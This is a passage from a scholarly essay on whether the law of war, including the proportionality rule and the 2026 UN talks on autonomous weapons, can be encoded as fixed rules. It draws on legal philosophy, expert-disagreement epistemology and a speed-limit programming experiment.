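Two of the three blocs prefer the total ban to the ban on excessive harm, two prefer the ban on excessive harm to no rule, and two prefer no rule to the total ban. If the chair first puts the total ban against no rule, the total ban loses, and the ban on excessive harm then defeats no rule. If the chair starts with the two bans, the total ban wins but then loses to no rule. The outcome depends on the order of the votes, and Shepsle concluded that it is a mistake to infer a majority's will from the result.

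In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin made a more philosophical objection to what he called the speaker's meaning view, on which a statute, like a remark, means whatever its speaker wanted the audience to understand. A judge applying this view has to decide whose states of mind count and how to combine them when they differ. For the Protocol, the candidates include the delegates, the ministries that instructed them, and the parliaments that approved the treaty decades later. The judge also has to decide which of a person's states of mind matter, since a delegate might have hoped that courts would read "excessive" strictly but expected them to read it loosely. Dworkin argued that historical research cannot answer these questions, because they are about who ought to have authority over the law. This claim is close to premise (4) of the argument from disagreement.

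Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, defended legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He agreed that nobody can find it by adding up legislators' private thoughts, but argued that groups can act on a shared plan even when their members have different motives. Two people can carry a piano upstairs together even if one is doing it for money and the other wants to hear it played. According to Ekins, legislators share a standing plan to make law through a known procedure. Each time they legislate, they also act on a particular plan, which is the proposal in front of them as they can all be expected to understand it. A member's secret hopes are not part of that plan. It also doesn't matter that some members never read the bill, because they voted to adopt it as the act of the whole body.

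This is a good answer to Radin for a parliament. A treaty conference is a harder case because its members may be enemies, it dissolves when the work is finished, and each state is bound only by its own consent. Still, the delegates in Geneva all knew which text they were considering. They shared a plan that attackers must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and no serious interpreter could claim that they meant to let attackers ignore civilian deaths. But a plan cannot include a step that its makers could not agree on, so a programmer can get the structure of the proportionality test from Ekins's account, but not *t*(*A*), the greatest harm allowed for a given advantage.

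### How "excessive" entered the Protocol

More than a hundred states took part in the conference, which opened in 1974, during the Vietnam War, and held four sessions through 1977. The ICRC had prepared a draft that prohibited attacks expected to cause civilian losses "disproportionate" to the military advantage. Several delegations, many of them from socialist states, disliked the idea of any such comparison. Romania's delegate warned that it would in effect let an attacker legally sacrifice part of the civilian population for a military advantage. Delegations from Western states with large air forces thought that a rule without any comparison would forbid almost every air attack on a defended town, and that armies would disregard it.

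The wording has changed twice since that draft.

| Text | Forbidden level of harm | Advantage that counts |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC draft, 1973 | disproportionate | direct and substantial |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | excessive | concrete and direct |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | clearly excessive | concrete and direct overall |

The delegates dropped "disproportionate" without replacing it with a figure, formula or list of examples. An informal working group negotiated much of the wording without keeping minutes, so the official records contain little about its reasons. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes Article 57, which repeats the proportionality test, as the product of a laborious compromise, and notes that several delegations regretted its imprecision. The air powers would not have supported a definition strict enough to allay Romania's fears.

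The conference adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that such a complex article would seriously hamper a country defending itself against an invader. The large majority shows that most states preferred the article to having none, but they may still have interpreted it differently.

About ten states, nearly all of them Western, then put on record that they read "advantage" as the advantage of the attack as a whole, and not only of isolated parts of it. Britain did so when it signed the Protocol in December 1977, Italy, Germany, Canada and others when they ratified it, and France when it joined in 2001. Australia and New Zealand added that the advantage includes the security of the attacking forces, which bears directly on the choice between the bomb and the infantry raid.

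The legal effect of these declarations is uncertain. They are not an agreement between all the parties. In its 2011 guide on reservations to treaties, the International Law Commission says that such declarations may help in interpreting a treaty but cannot change what it requires. Most of the other parties have not commented on them. Their silence may mean they agree, or that they saw no reason to comment on another party's opinion.

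Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. The drafters added "clearly" because they were defining when a person should go to prison and reasonably wanted to exclude borderline cases. The addition of "overall" could clarify what the Protocol meant all along, as states that made the declarations might argue, or it could be a change that applies only in criminal trials. At the Rome conference, the ICRC maintained that the word did not alter existing law. Article 10 of the Statute is also a reason for caution, because it bars using these definitions to limit existing rules for other purposes.

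### Two programs with the same instructions

Suppose an army plans to cross a river in the south. To draw enemy reserves away, it will also bomb a bridge in the north, where it does not plan to cross. Planners expect 12 civilian deaths from the northern strike and 20 from a strike in the south. Two programmers must encode the proportionality rule as its makers intended. Both use the same invented limits on civilian deaths: 5 for the northern bridge judged alone, 30 for the southern target, and 50 for the two strikes judged as one operation.

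The first programmer relies on the words "concrete and direct" and on the ICRC's commentary, according to which the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, so remote benefits do not count. Her program tests each strike separately. It permits the southern strike, because the harm (20) is less than the advantage (30), and forbids the northern one, because the harm (12) is more than the advantage (5). The second programmer relies on the declarations. His program adds up the harm and the advantage of the whole operation and permits both strikes, because the total harm (32) is less than the total advantage (50).

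Each side can cite people who took part in making the treaty. The first could object that most of the declarations came years after the conference, although Britain's came within six months. The second could object that the ICRC, which wrote the commentary, is not a party to the Protocol. Neither objection establishes which reading the 77 states had in mind when they voted, or whether they had one in mind at all.

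The second programmer must also decide where the whole attack ends. Lawyers who accept the declarations generally deny that an attack can include the entire war, since victory could then justify almost any strike. He needs a boundary in hours, in kilometres or by level of command, and the declarations contain none. The first programmer must also decide whether to cap civilian losses. The ICRC's commentary rejects the idea that a very important advantage can justify very high civilian losses, and concludes that incidental losses should never be extensive. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein replied that this confuses "extensive" with "excessive". She must add a fixed ceiling for all targets if she follows the commentary, but can let *t*(*A*) keep rising with *A* if she follows Dinstein.

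### Words that each side can read its own way

Hart's vehicle rule was unclear because the council had not foreseen toy cars, but negotiators sometimes foresee a dispute and choose words that leave it open, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The standard example is Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war, which calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has stressed the absence of "the" before "territories" and argued that it need not withdraw from all of them. Arab governments have pointed to the French version, which can be read as referring to all the territories, and to the preamble's rejection of acquiring territory by war. With more precise wording in either direction, the resolution would probably not have passed unanimously.

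Parties who sign a text that is deliberately ambiguous on a disputed point still benefit from agreeing on everything else, and each may hope that later practice will favour its own reading. The negotiators took care not to form a common intention about the disputed words, so an interpreter who searches for one will not find it.

"Excessive" may not be ambiguous in this sense. The delegates may have left it open because they trusted commanders to judge each case in good faith, which resembles the view that Cohen reports. If so, they did share an intention, which was that commanders should decide on the facts at the time. That intention would help a programmer no more than deliberate ambiguity would, because a programmer who fixes the limit years beforehand would be making the decision that the delegates meant to leave to a commander.

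### The talks on autonomous weapons

Current negotiations on autonomous weapons show how such wording comes about. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept this wording.

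The group agreed on its elements in the first days of September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, the elements call for the weapons to operate under a responsible human chain of command, with suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of use. Operators should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. The elements also include measures against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much, and they state that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

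Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states reached agreement after weakening the text at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A future interpreter could take the removal of the predictability requirement as evidence that states rejected a duty to use only predictable weapons. Another could answer that IHL already requires attackers to foresee the effects of their weapons, so the deletion changed nothing.

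Governments began to read the agreed elements differently within days. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the UN's automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the French delegate counts "clear prohibitions" among them. But according to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC held that the group had been unable to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. The elements also require "control and human judgment". Russia told the meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria wanted humans to remain in control at all times and warned against a multitude of national interpretations. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to exercise judgement and control.

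Türkiye was more explicit. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, its delegate put several understandings on record before the group adopted the report. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the text to refer only to obligations that each state already has. It does not accept that the passages containing it reflect settled customary law, and it notes that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also denies that "control and human judgment" is a new legal standard or requires constant direct control of a weapon. The chair promised to include the statement in the record. Britain similarly stated its understanding of the proportionality rule in a 1977 declaration, but Türkiye made its statement before there was a treaty to interpret.

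### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group also had to define autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish a standard view from a demanding one. The standard view, which the Pentagon and the ICRC share, is much the same as the definition by Boulanin and colleagues. It covers some missile interceptors and even landmines, which armies have used for decades. Britain's defence ministry took the much narrower demanding view in 2017, when it reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any. Lundgren and Wood think this definition, which Britain softened in 2022, served a political aim, because hardly anything could satisfy it.

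In 2025 the chair's text covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy over whether to add "identify". By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, included all three verbs. Adding a verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform every listed function. A drone that selects its targets from objects a human analyst has already identified might fall outside the definition.

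The final version refers to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood consider this far too broad. A weapon that only shoots down missiles is capable of killing if the debris lands on a town. The chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript gives their objection some support. He insists that a system's capabilities matter, not what its makers designed it for, and adds that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on purpose.

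He also explained an exception for attacks in which humans choose the specific target or group of targets. It applies if the people planning the attack have picked out, for example, a particular formation, but not if they specify a class of objects and the system decides which members to hit. So an officer who sends a weapon against six trucks she has identified, at a time she has chosen, is not using an autonomous weapon in this sense, but she would be if she sent the same weapon to destroy any military truck in the valley. A programmer would still have to decide what happens if a seventh truck joins the convoy before the weapon arrives. No delegation disputed the chair's reading at that session, though Türkiye described the definition as merely descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

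### An instrument of unspecified nature

At the Convention's Review Conference in November 2026, the United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that states could update it easily and apply it at once without ratification. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states instead wanted a draft protocol within a year. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. 日本時事新聞 lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. Unlike the General Assembly, the Convention requires consensus, so each of the five that is a party to it has a veto, and the agreed wording cannot show what most states wanted.

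Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. Their report, due in 2028, will recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 points out that the decision does not use the word "negotiate", but ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

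The ICRC's proposals would make parts of a future rule set easier to write. In a paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. A machine that followed both rules would not need to be programmed to determine whether a civilian with a rifle is taking part in hostilities. The group did not agree to either proposal.

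If states adopt a protocol, interpreters will have plenty of preparatory work to consult. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two versions of the group's working text from the final year, two drafts of its report, and the chair's separate suggestions on the definition. Interpreters will have less evidence of how the compromises came about. According to Anews, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that observers could not attend many of the November discussions.

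## What disagreement among competent experts shows

Premise (3) of the argument from disagreement is that the conflict between experts would persist even with more information or care. The meetings on direct participation in hostilities come close to testing this. The ICRC's specialists debated the questions for years and still disagreed about home-made bombs and about civilians who fight repeatedly. The proportionality experiment did not test the premise, because its respondents never heard one another's reasons.

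A disagreement that persists after discussion can have several causes, and the cause matters to anyone writing a rule set. The electrician guards the brigade headquarters three nights a week, and the lawyers disagree about whether the enemy may attack him on his free days. The law may contain no answer, or it may contain an answer that one of the lawyers has missed. Or perhaps people of good judgement could recognise the right verdict in each such case, but no rule anyone could write would produce all those verdicts.

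| Why the experts disagree | What an author does by choosing an answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| There is no right answer | Makes policy, and cannot be mistaken about the law | Authority to decide |
| There is one, but nobody knows which it is | Makes a guess that may be wrong | Better evidence, and rules that are easy to correct |
| There is one, but no stated rule captures it | Writes a rule that will sometimes give the wrong verdict | Limits on where the rule applies |

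### Whether there is a right answer

The philosopher J.L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral disagreement is evidence against objective moral values. Moral codes differ between societies, periods and classes. Mackie conceded that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, and he thought this a poor explanation of moral disagreement. He found it more plausible that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society than that they adopted monogamy because they perceived it was right. If moral codes reflect ways of life, their differences can be explained without objective values that some societies see more clearly than others. Mackie concluded that there are no such values and that ordinary moral judgements, which presuppose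 them, are all false. This position is called error theory.

One reply is that people share basic principles and merely apply them in different circumstances. Mackie partly accepted this, but thought people often respond directly to an act, without deriving their response from any principle.

The Israeli experiment on targeted killings shows how hard it is to test Mackie's explanation. Given the same facts, hawks were much more likely than doves to judge a plan proportionate. Mackie could say that the verdicts simply express the respondents' politics. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are objectively true, could equally say that politics distorts the judgement of one group or both, as a drug company's money may distort a scientist's.

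Philosophers also disagree about whether Mackie was right. If persistent disagreement were enough to show that a question has no answer, that question would have none either. This does not refute Mackie, because he relied on a particular explanation of moral disagreement, not on the mere fact of it. But anyone who uses his argument against a rule set needs such an explanation too, and cannot just point out that lawyers have been arguing about the electrician for years.

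People make law, so it can have answers even if Mackie is right about morality. Dworkin went much further in essays from the 1970s. His right-answer thesis was that almost every legal question in a developed legal system has a right answer, even if competent lawyers will never agree on it. He imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability, who looks for the theory that best fits and morally justifies the existing statutes and decisions. For Dworkin, the right answer is whatever follows from that theory. Two theories could tie, but he expected this to be very rare where there are many statutes and decisions to fit.

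He argued that a legal claim can be true even if lawyers do not agree on a way to prove it. He also warned against inferring "there is no answer" from "I am not sure". A lawyer who is unsure about the electrician's status can admit it, but one who calls that status indeterminate has taken a third position and has to show that the arguments on each side fail or balance exactly.

Mackie replied in *The Third Theory of Law* (1977) that Dworkin had made the law depend on which theory is morally best. Mackie thought such moral judgements were partly subjective, so on Dworkin's account, statements about the law would be partly subjective too.

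Even someone who sides with Dworkin should be cautious about extending his thesis to IHL. Hercules would at least have a treaty text, several national manuals and the Israeli judgment of 2006 to help him decide the electrician's case, but he would have almost nothing to help him decide whether 50 or 125 deaths are too many for an attack on a headquarters. With so little case law to fit, ties between answers might be common.

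Few philosophers accept Mackie's general conclusion. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 1,785 philosophers, about 23 per cent of those it invited. According to its *Survey Results*, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Only 5 per cent of those who answered a more detailed question favoured error theory. Philosophers were more evenly divided about law, with 39 per cent favouring legal positivism, the family of views that includes Hart's, and 45 per cent favouring its rivals. Designers of a rule set therefore cannot assume that philosophers have settled whether the law always has an answer.

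A question with no single right answer may still have many wrong ones. Suppose the law permits any cap between 50 and 125 for the headquarters. An author who chooses 80 has not misread the law, but one who copies the officer whose limit was roughly a million has. The choice among the permitted caps still matters, because a higher cap puts more of the residents at risk. By contrast, countries can choose freely whether to drive on the left or the right because nobody is much worse off either way.

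### Two equally reliable lawyers

Suppose instead that there is a right answer about the electrician and that two lawyers are trying to find it. Each is right on 80 per cent of such yes-or-no questions. Their mistakes are independent, and before they study a question, yes and no are equally likely to be right. In 100 such questions, both lawyers will be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4. They will disagree on the other 32, and each will be right on 16 of those.

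After reading the file, the first lawyer should be 80 per cent confident in her verdict. If her colleague agrees, her confidence should rise to about 94 per cent, because they are right in 64 of the 68 cases in which they agree. If he disagrees, it should fall to 50 per cent.

Adam Elga defended this result in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argued that people who disagree with an epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as they are to be right about the question, should give both opinions equal weight. If the first lawyer instead stays 80 per cent confident whenever the two disagree, she will expect to be right in about 26 of the 32 disputes, although she is right in only 16. She could even conclude that her colleague is a much worse lawyer than she is, without ever having checked an answer.

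David Christensen reached a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thought that each should become much less confident, and that neither may conclude that the other made the mistake without a reason that is independent of the disputed calculation. If the friend's figure were $450, more than the whole bill, common sense would provide such a reason. A lawyer could set aside the limit of a million deaths for a similar reason, but not a limit of 125.

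Thomas Kelly objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that giving both opinions equal weight can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the treaties, manuals and judgments support a probability of 20 per cent that the enemy may attack the electrician on his free days. The first lawyer reads them well and arrives at 20 per cent, while her colleague reads them badly and arrives at 80. If both move to 50, the careful reader changes her estimate as much as the careless one, and what the documents support makes no difference to their final estimate. Kelly thought that the documents and the two opinions all count as evidence, so the first lawyer should move towards her colleague's estimate, but perhaps not as far as 50.

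Christensen's side can answer that the lawyer cannot tell from her own confidence which of the two read the file well, since a careless reader may feel just as confident. Kelly would say that her reasons are still good ones regardless. His argument is persuasive about what she may believe, but it is less useful to the residents and soldiers who must live with a rule set. They may know only that two well-qualified lawyers examined the same law and disagreed, so the author's confidence gives them only weak evidence that the author is right.

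If one expert proposes a cap of 50 deaths and another a cap of 125, a programmer who considers them equally reliable should give each cap the same credence. This is not a reason to encode the average, 87.5, which neither expert thinks is correct. The programmer must still decide what to do while unsure which answer is right, and philosophers also disagree about how to make that decision.

More experts would help if their mistakes were independent. If a third lawyer, also right 80 per cent of the time, agrees with the first, the probability that they are right returns to 80 per cent. But if the third lawyer learned the law from the first and repeats her mistakes, the extra vote adds little evidence. The American officers in the proportionality experiment had trained in the same law, so a majority among them would be weaker evidence than the same majority among people with different training.

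Elga saw that his rule might seem to require people to give up their views on every controversial subject. He replied that the parties to real disputes often do not regard each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, and each may think the other wrong about most of those. Schmitt and Melzer likewise disagree about cooks, human shields and the purpose of the rule on direct participation, so each could reasonably think the other less reliable on the status of a part-time fighter. Neither then has to abandon his position, but a programmer with no view on the related questions has no way to choose between them.

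In the PhilPapers survey, 70 per cent of those who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent thought they cannot. If the majority is right, neither lawyer in a lasting dispute has to have been careless, as premise (3) assumes. But if the question has a single right answer, at least one of them must still be wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

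The example assumed that everyone knew each lawyer was right 80 per cent of the time. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), Sarah McGrath doubted that anyone could know how often a person's moral judgements are right. People who know no meteorology can identify a good weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather. But nobody can compare a person's moral verdicts with the moral facts. They can only be checked against other people's verdicts, which may be the ones in dispute.

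McGrath also argued that a controversial moral belief is not knowledge if the believer has no more reason to think his opponents are mistaken than to think he is. Her two points support each other, since people who cannot identify moral experts will rarely have an independent reason to prefer their own side.

Lawyers are at least partly easier to assess than ethicists, because they can be right or wrong about what a treaty says, and where courts decide many cases, their predictions build a track record. But the training, information and care that make someone a competent expert do not guarantee reliability. The ICRC's specialists had all three, yet when they disagreed about the bomb-maker, there was no later event to show which of them had been right.

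Being a professional ethicist seems to be a poor indicator of moral conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including charitable giving, blood donation and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, but did not behave clearly better on any of them. A person can judge well and act badly, so this does not show that ethicists' opinions are worthless, but it does mean that their conduct offers no clear support for those opinions.

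Fiery Cushman and Schwitzgebel later found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected their verdicts at least as much as other people's. Some disagreement among philosophers may therefore come from irrelevant influences that better procedures could remove, contrary to premise (3). The evidence that such influences affect experts in the law and ethics of war is much weaker.

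Philosophers rarely follow Elga's advice with one another. Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics calls them notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other (*Are Philosophers Absurd?*, LSE, 2026). This scepticism prolongs their disagreements but makes their agreements more informative, because fewer of them are copying a colleague.

The PhilPapers survey asked about the three main theories of right and wrong. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, consequentialists judge acts by their results alone, and virtue ethicists start from good character. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

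| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |

No single theory is accepted by most philosophers, so a designer could not derive a rule set from a majority view. But the respondents agreed much more about some particular questions. Sixty-three per cent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13 per cent would not. Fifty-six per cent would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 22 per cent would push him. Three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible.

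The survey contained no question about killing in war, and it covered mainly philosophers who publish in English. It still suggests that experts can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Designers of a rule set mostly need verdicts, so they could use that agreement where it exists. They would have more trouble with a case that nobody had considered, since a deontologist and a consequentialist who agree about the trolley problem may reach different verdicts on the new case.

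### Judgement without rules

Agreement on verdicts does not guarantee that anyone can state a rule that yields them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this possibility to argue against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that would survive any improvement in sensors or software. In outline, it has two premises and a conclusion:

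- **M1.** A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
- **M2.** Moral judgement is not codifiable.
- **M3.** So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

If decisions to kill in war require moral judgement, it follows that nobody should leave them to machines.

For M2, Purves and colleagues relied partly on John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell thought that however subtle a set of moral rules was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He drew on a point from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add two may write 1,004 after 1,000 and insist that he is carrying on in the same way. His teacher could give him another rule for applying the first, but he could misapply that too. At some point he simply has to see what the rule requires. McDowell thought that a kind person similarly sees what a situation calls for, rather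 than working it out from a formula.

Purves and colleagues also cited Dancy's particularism, which opposes the moral generalist view that morality is best understood in terms of principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Likewise, in war, a rifle lying beside a man may be a sign that he has given up, or that he is waiting for a patrol to come closer.

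In the PhilPapers survey, 34 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question favoured particularism, while 55 per cent favoured generalism. Experts therefore also disagree about the argument that rule sets cannot capture morality. But generalists can accept M2 as well. Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, says that applying those rules requires sensitivity, imagination and interpretation.

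Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied to Dancy that principles can include their own exceptions, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". Dancy could answer that the list of exceptions would never end. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a harder objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn words such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new acts. The acts must share some pattern, or nobody could learn the word, and a long enough description could in principle capture that pattern. McDowell would answer that only people who share the relevant concerns can see the pattern, and that someone who described the acts in neutral terms would find nothing in common between them.

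In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović argues that nobody can codify moral judgement because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. He therefore thinks critics who insist that machines match human moral judgement are asking more of machines than of people. He also rejects the idea that interpretation is more than a mechanical process, since the brain obeys the laws of physics.

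M1 is easier to attack. The legal philosopher John Danaher points out that programmers can give a machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical method for working out its own moral principles from them, instead of writing the principles in themselves. He adds that a computer might one day emulate a human brain, which would also avoid the need to state rules. He admits that both techniques may have limits, but considers it unwise to claim that an artificial system could never do something in principle.

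The argument depends on what "codifiable" means. A trained network is a very long list of numbers and instructions for combining them, so in a loose sense whatever it does follows from a code. M1 is true in that sense, but McDowell's remarks give little support to M2, because they are about rules that people draw up. If codifying a practice means stating rules that people can understand and check, as this discussion has assumed, M2 is much more plausible. But then M1 is doubtful, because a network might learn to give the right verdicts without anyone being able to state its rules. The argument works only if a single meaning makes both premises true, and it is not clear that any does. How well these networks judge such cases is an empirical question.

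Purves and colleagues had another reason for accepting M1. They thought that moral judgement might require consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and particular verdicts until they fit together, and that no programmed machine could have whichever of these was required. They noted that only a minority of philosophers of mind thought a robot could be conscious. In the PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. The survey covered philosophers in general, not just philosophers of mind, but its results hardly suggest a consensus against machine consciousness.

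Experts also dispute the step from M3 to a ban. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is morally flawed simply because a machine made it. As Arandjelović quotes her, she thinks a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner, because a conscientious officer can restrict its use to situations where someone can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. Rules for a warship far from any civilian vessel could be adequate even if no rules could cover a crowded street. Arandjelović thinks this concedes too much to the critics. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and defends delegating even the formulation of law to machines, starting from similarities between the structures of law and morality.

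Burri's proposal is the most useful of these for a programmer, because it requires much less than a complete code. A rule can give sufficient conditions for a permissible attack without giving necessary ones. "Attack an incoming missile over open water" might never permit a wrongful attack, though it fails to permit many lawful ones. The officer still has to recognise when the conditions hold, and unforeseen exceptions could arise at sea too. For example, a missile's debris might fall on a fishing boat that the sensors had missed.

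Purves and colleagues raised a separate objection that applies even to a machine that never gives a wrong verdict. They argued that soldiers must act for the right reasons when they kill, and that machines cannot act for reasons. They compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who enjoys following orders and obeys the laws of war, but is completely indifferent to the suffering he causes. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, answers that the objection would also count against driverless cars, which sometimes have to make life-or-death decisions. Purves and colleagues allowed that benefits could outweigh their objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The objection does not depend on disagreement among experts.

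### Agreement without rules and rules without agreement

Arandjelović treats disagreement as part of what makes morality uncodifiable, but disagreement and uncodifiability can each occur without the other. Native speakers of English agree about whether thousands of sentences are grammatical, although no linguist has written a complete grammar that predicts all their judgements. Similarly, ten experienced soldiers might watch recordings of people approaching a checkpoint and agree about which were trying to surrender. If asked for the rule, they might mention raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped weapon, but they would then remember a wounded man who could not raise his hands and a fighter who raised his to get closer.

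Experts can also disagree about rules that are very easy to encode. Given the brigade's duty roster, a programmer could write a line of code that allows attacks on the electrician only during his shifts, or one that allows them as long as his name is on the roster, and either would run without error. Likewise, a programmer can raise a cap from 50 deaths to 125 by editing one number.

| | Easy to state as a rule | Hard to state as a rule |
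|---|---|---|
| **Experts largely agree** | Using a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently | Whether a man at a checkpoint is trying to surrender |
| **Experts disagree** | Whether a part-time guard is a lawful target on his free days | How much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify |

If the only problem in the proportionality experiments were that no rule captures good judgement, experts who had that judgement should have given similar answers to the same case, as the soldiers at the checkpoint did. But the academics and officers disagreed. A follower of McDowell could say that many of them lacked the necessary sensitivity, but would then have to answer McGrath's question of how anyone could tell which ones had it. The disagreement more likely had several causes, including different guesses about the headquarters' value and a law that may allow a range of answers.

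The two problems also need different remedies. States could settle the electrician's status in a new protocol, and the programmer would then know which rule to encode. But even if all states agreed that a machine must never fire on a man who is trying to surrender, the programmer would still have to find a way for the machine to recognise the attempt.

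## What happens when rules are coded by hand or learned by models

Premise (1) of the argument from disagreement is that, before the fighting starts, a rule set must fix one answer for each case it covers. This would hardly matter if the law already contained those answers and programmers only had to copy them. Researchers have tested that possibility with civilian laws, where they can give several people the same short text and compare the programs they write.

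### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which seem to need no interpretation. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each received a file of speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and another with the speed limits along the route. They had two weeks to write, without collaborating, a program that found the violations and issued mock tickets.

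The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

For the same drive of about an hour, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an article on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, put the highest count at more than 500 tickets. They add that the route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none. The programs written to the specification differed less from one another, but they still differed.

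A hypothetical drive shows how such gaps arise. The speed limit is 50 miles an hour, and a computer records the car's speed once a second. The car travels at 53 for 40 seconds, slows to 49 for five seconds, and then travels at 54 for a minute.

| Programmer's choice | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 100 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
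| The same, but stretches less than ten seconds apart count as one | 1 |
| No ticket within five miles an hour of the limit | 0 |

All four programmers know the speed limit and agree about the car's speed at every second, but the sign does not define what counts as one offence. Nobody needed a definition when a police officer took one reading and stopped the car. IHL has a similar gap, and experts disagree about whether a weapon that strikes six vehicles in an afternoon has carried out one attack or six.

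The allowance in the last row is also a matter of judgement. Police officers usually tolerate speeds five or ten miles an hour over the limit. Practical Ethics mentions a good reason for some tolerance, which is that the car in the experiment exceeded the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to it. A programmer who accepts this reason still has to choose the size of the allowance, because the law does not specify one.

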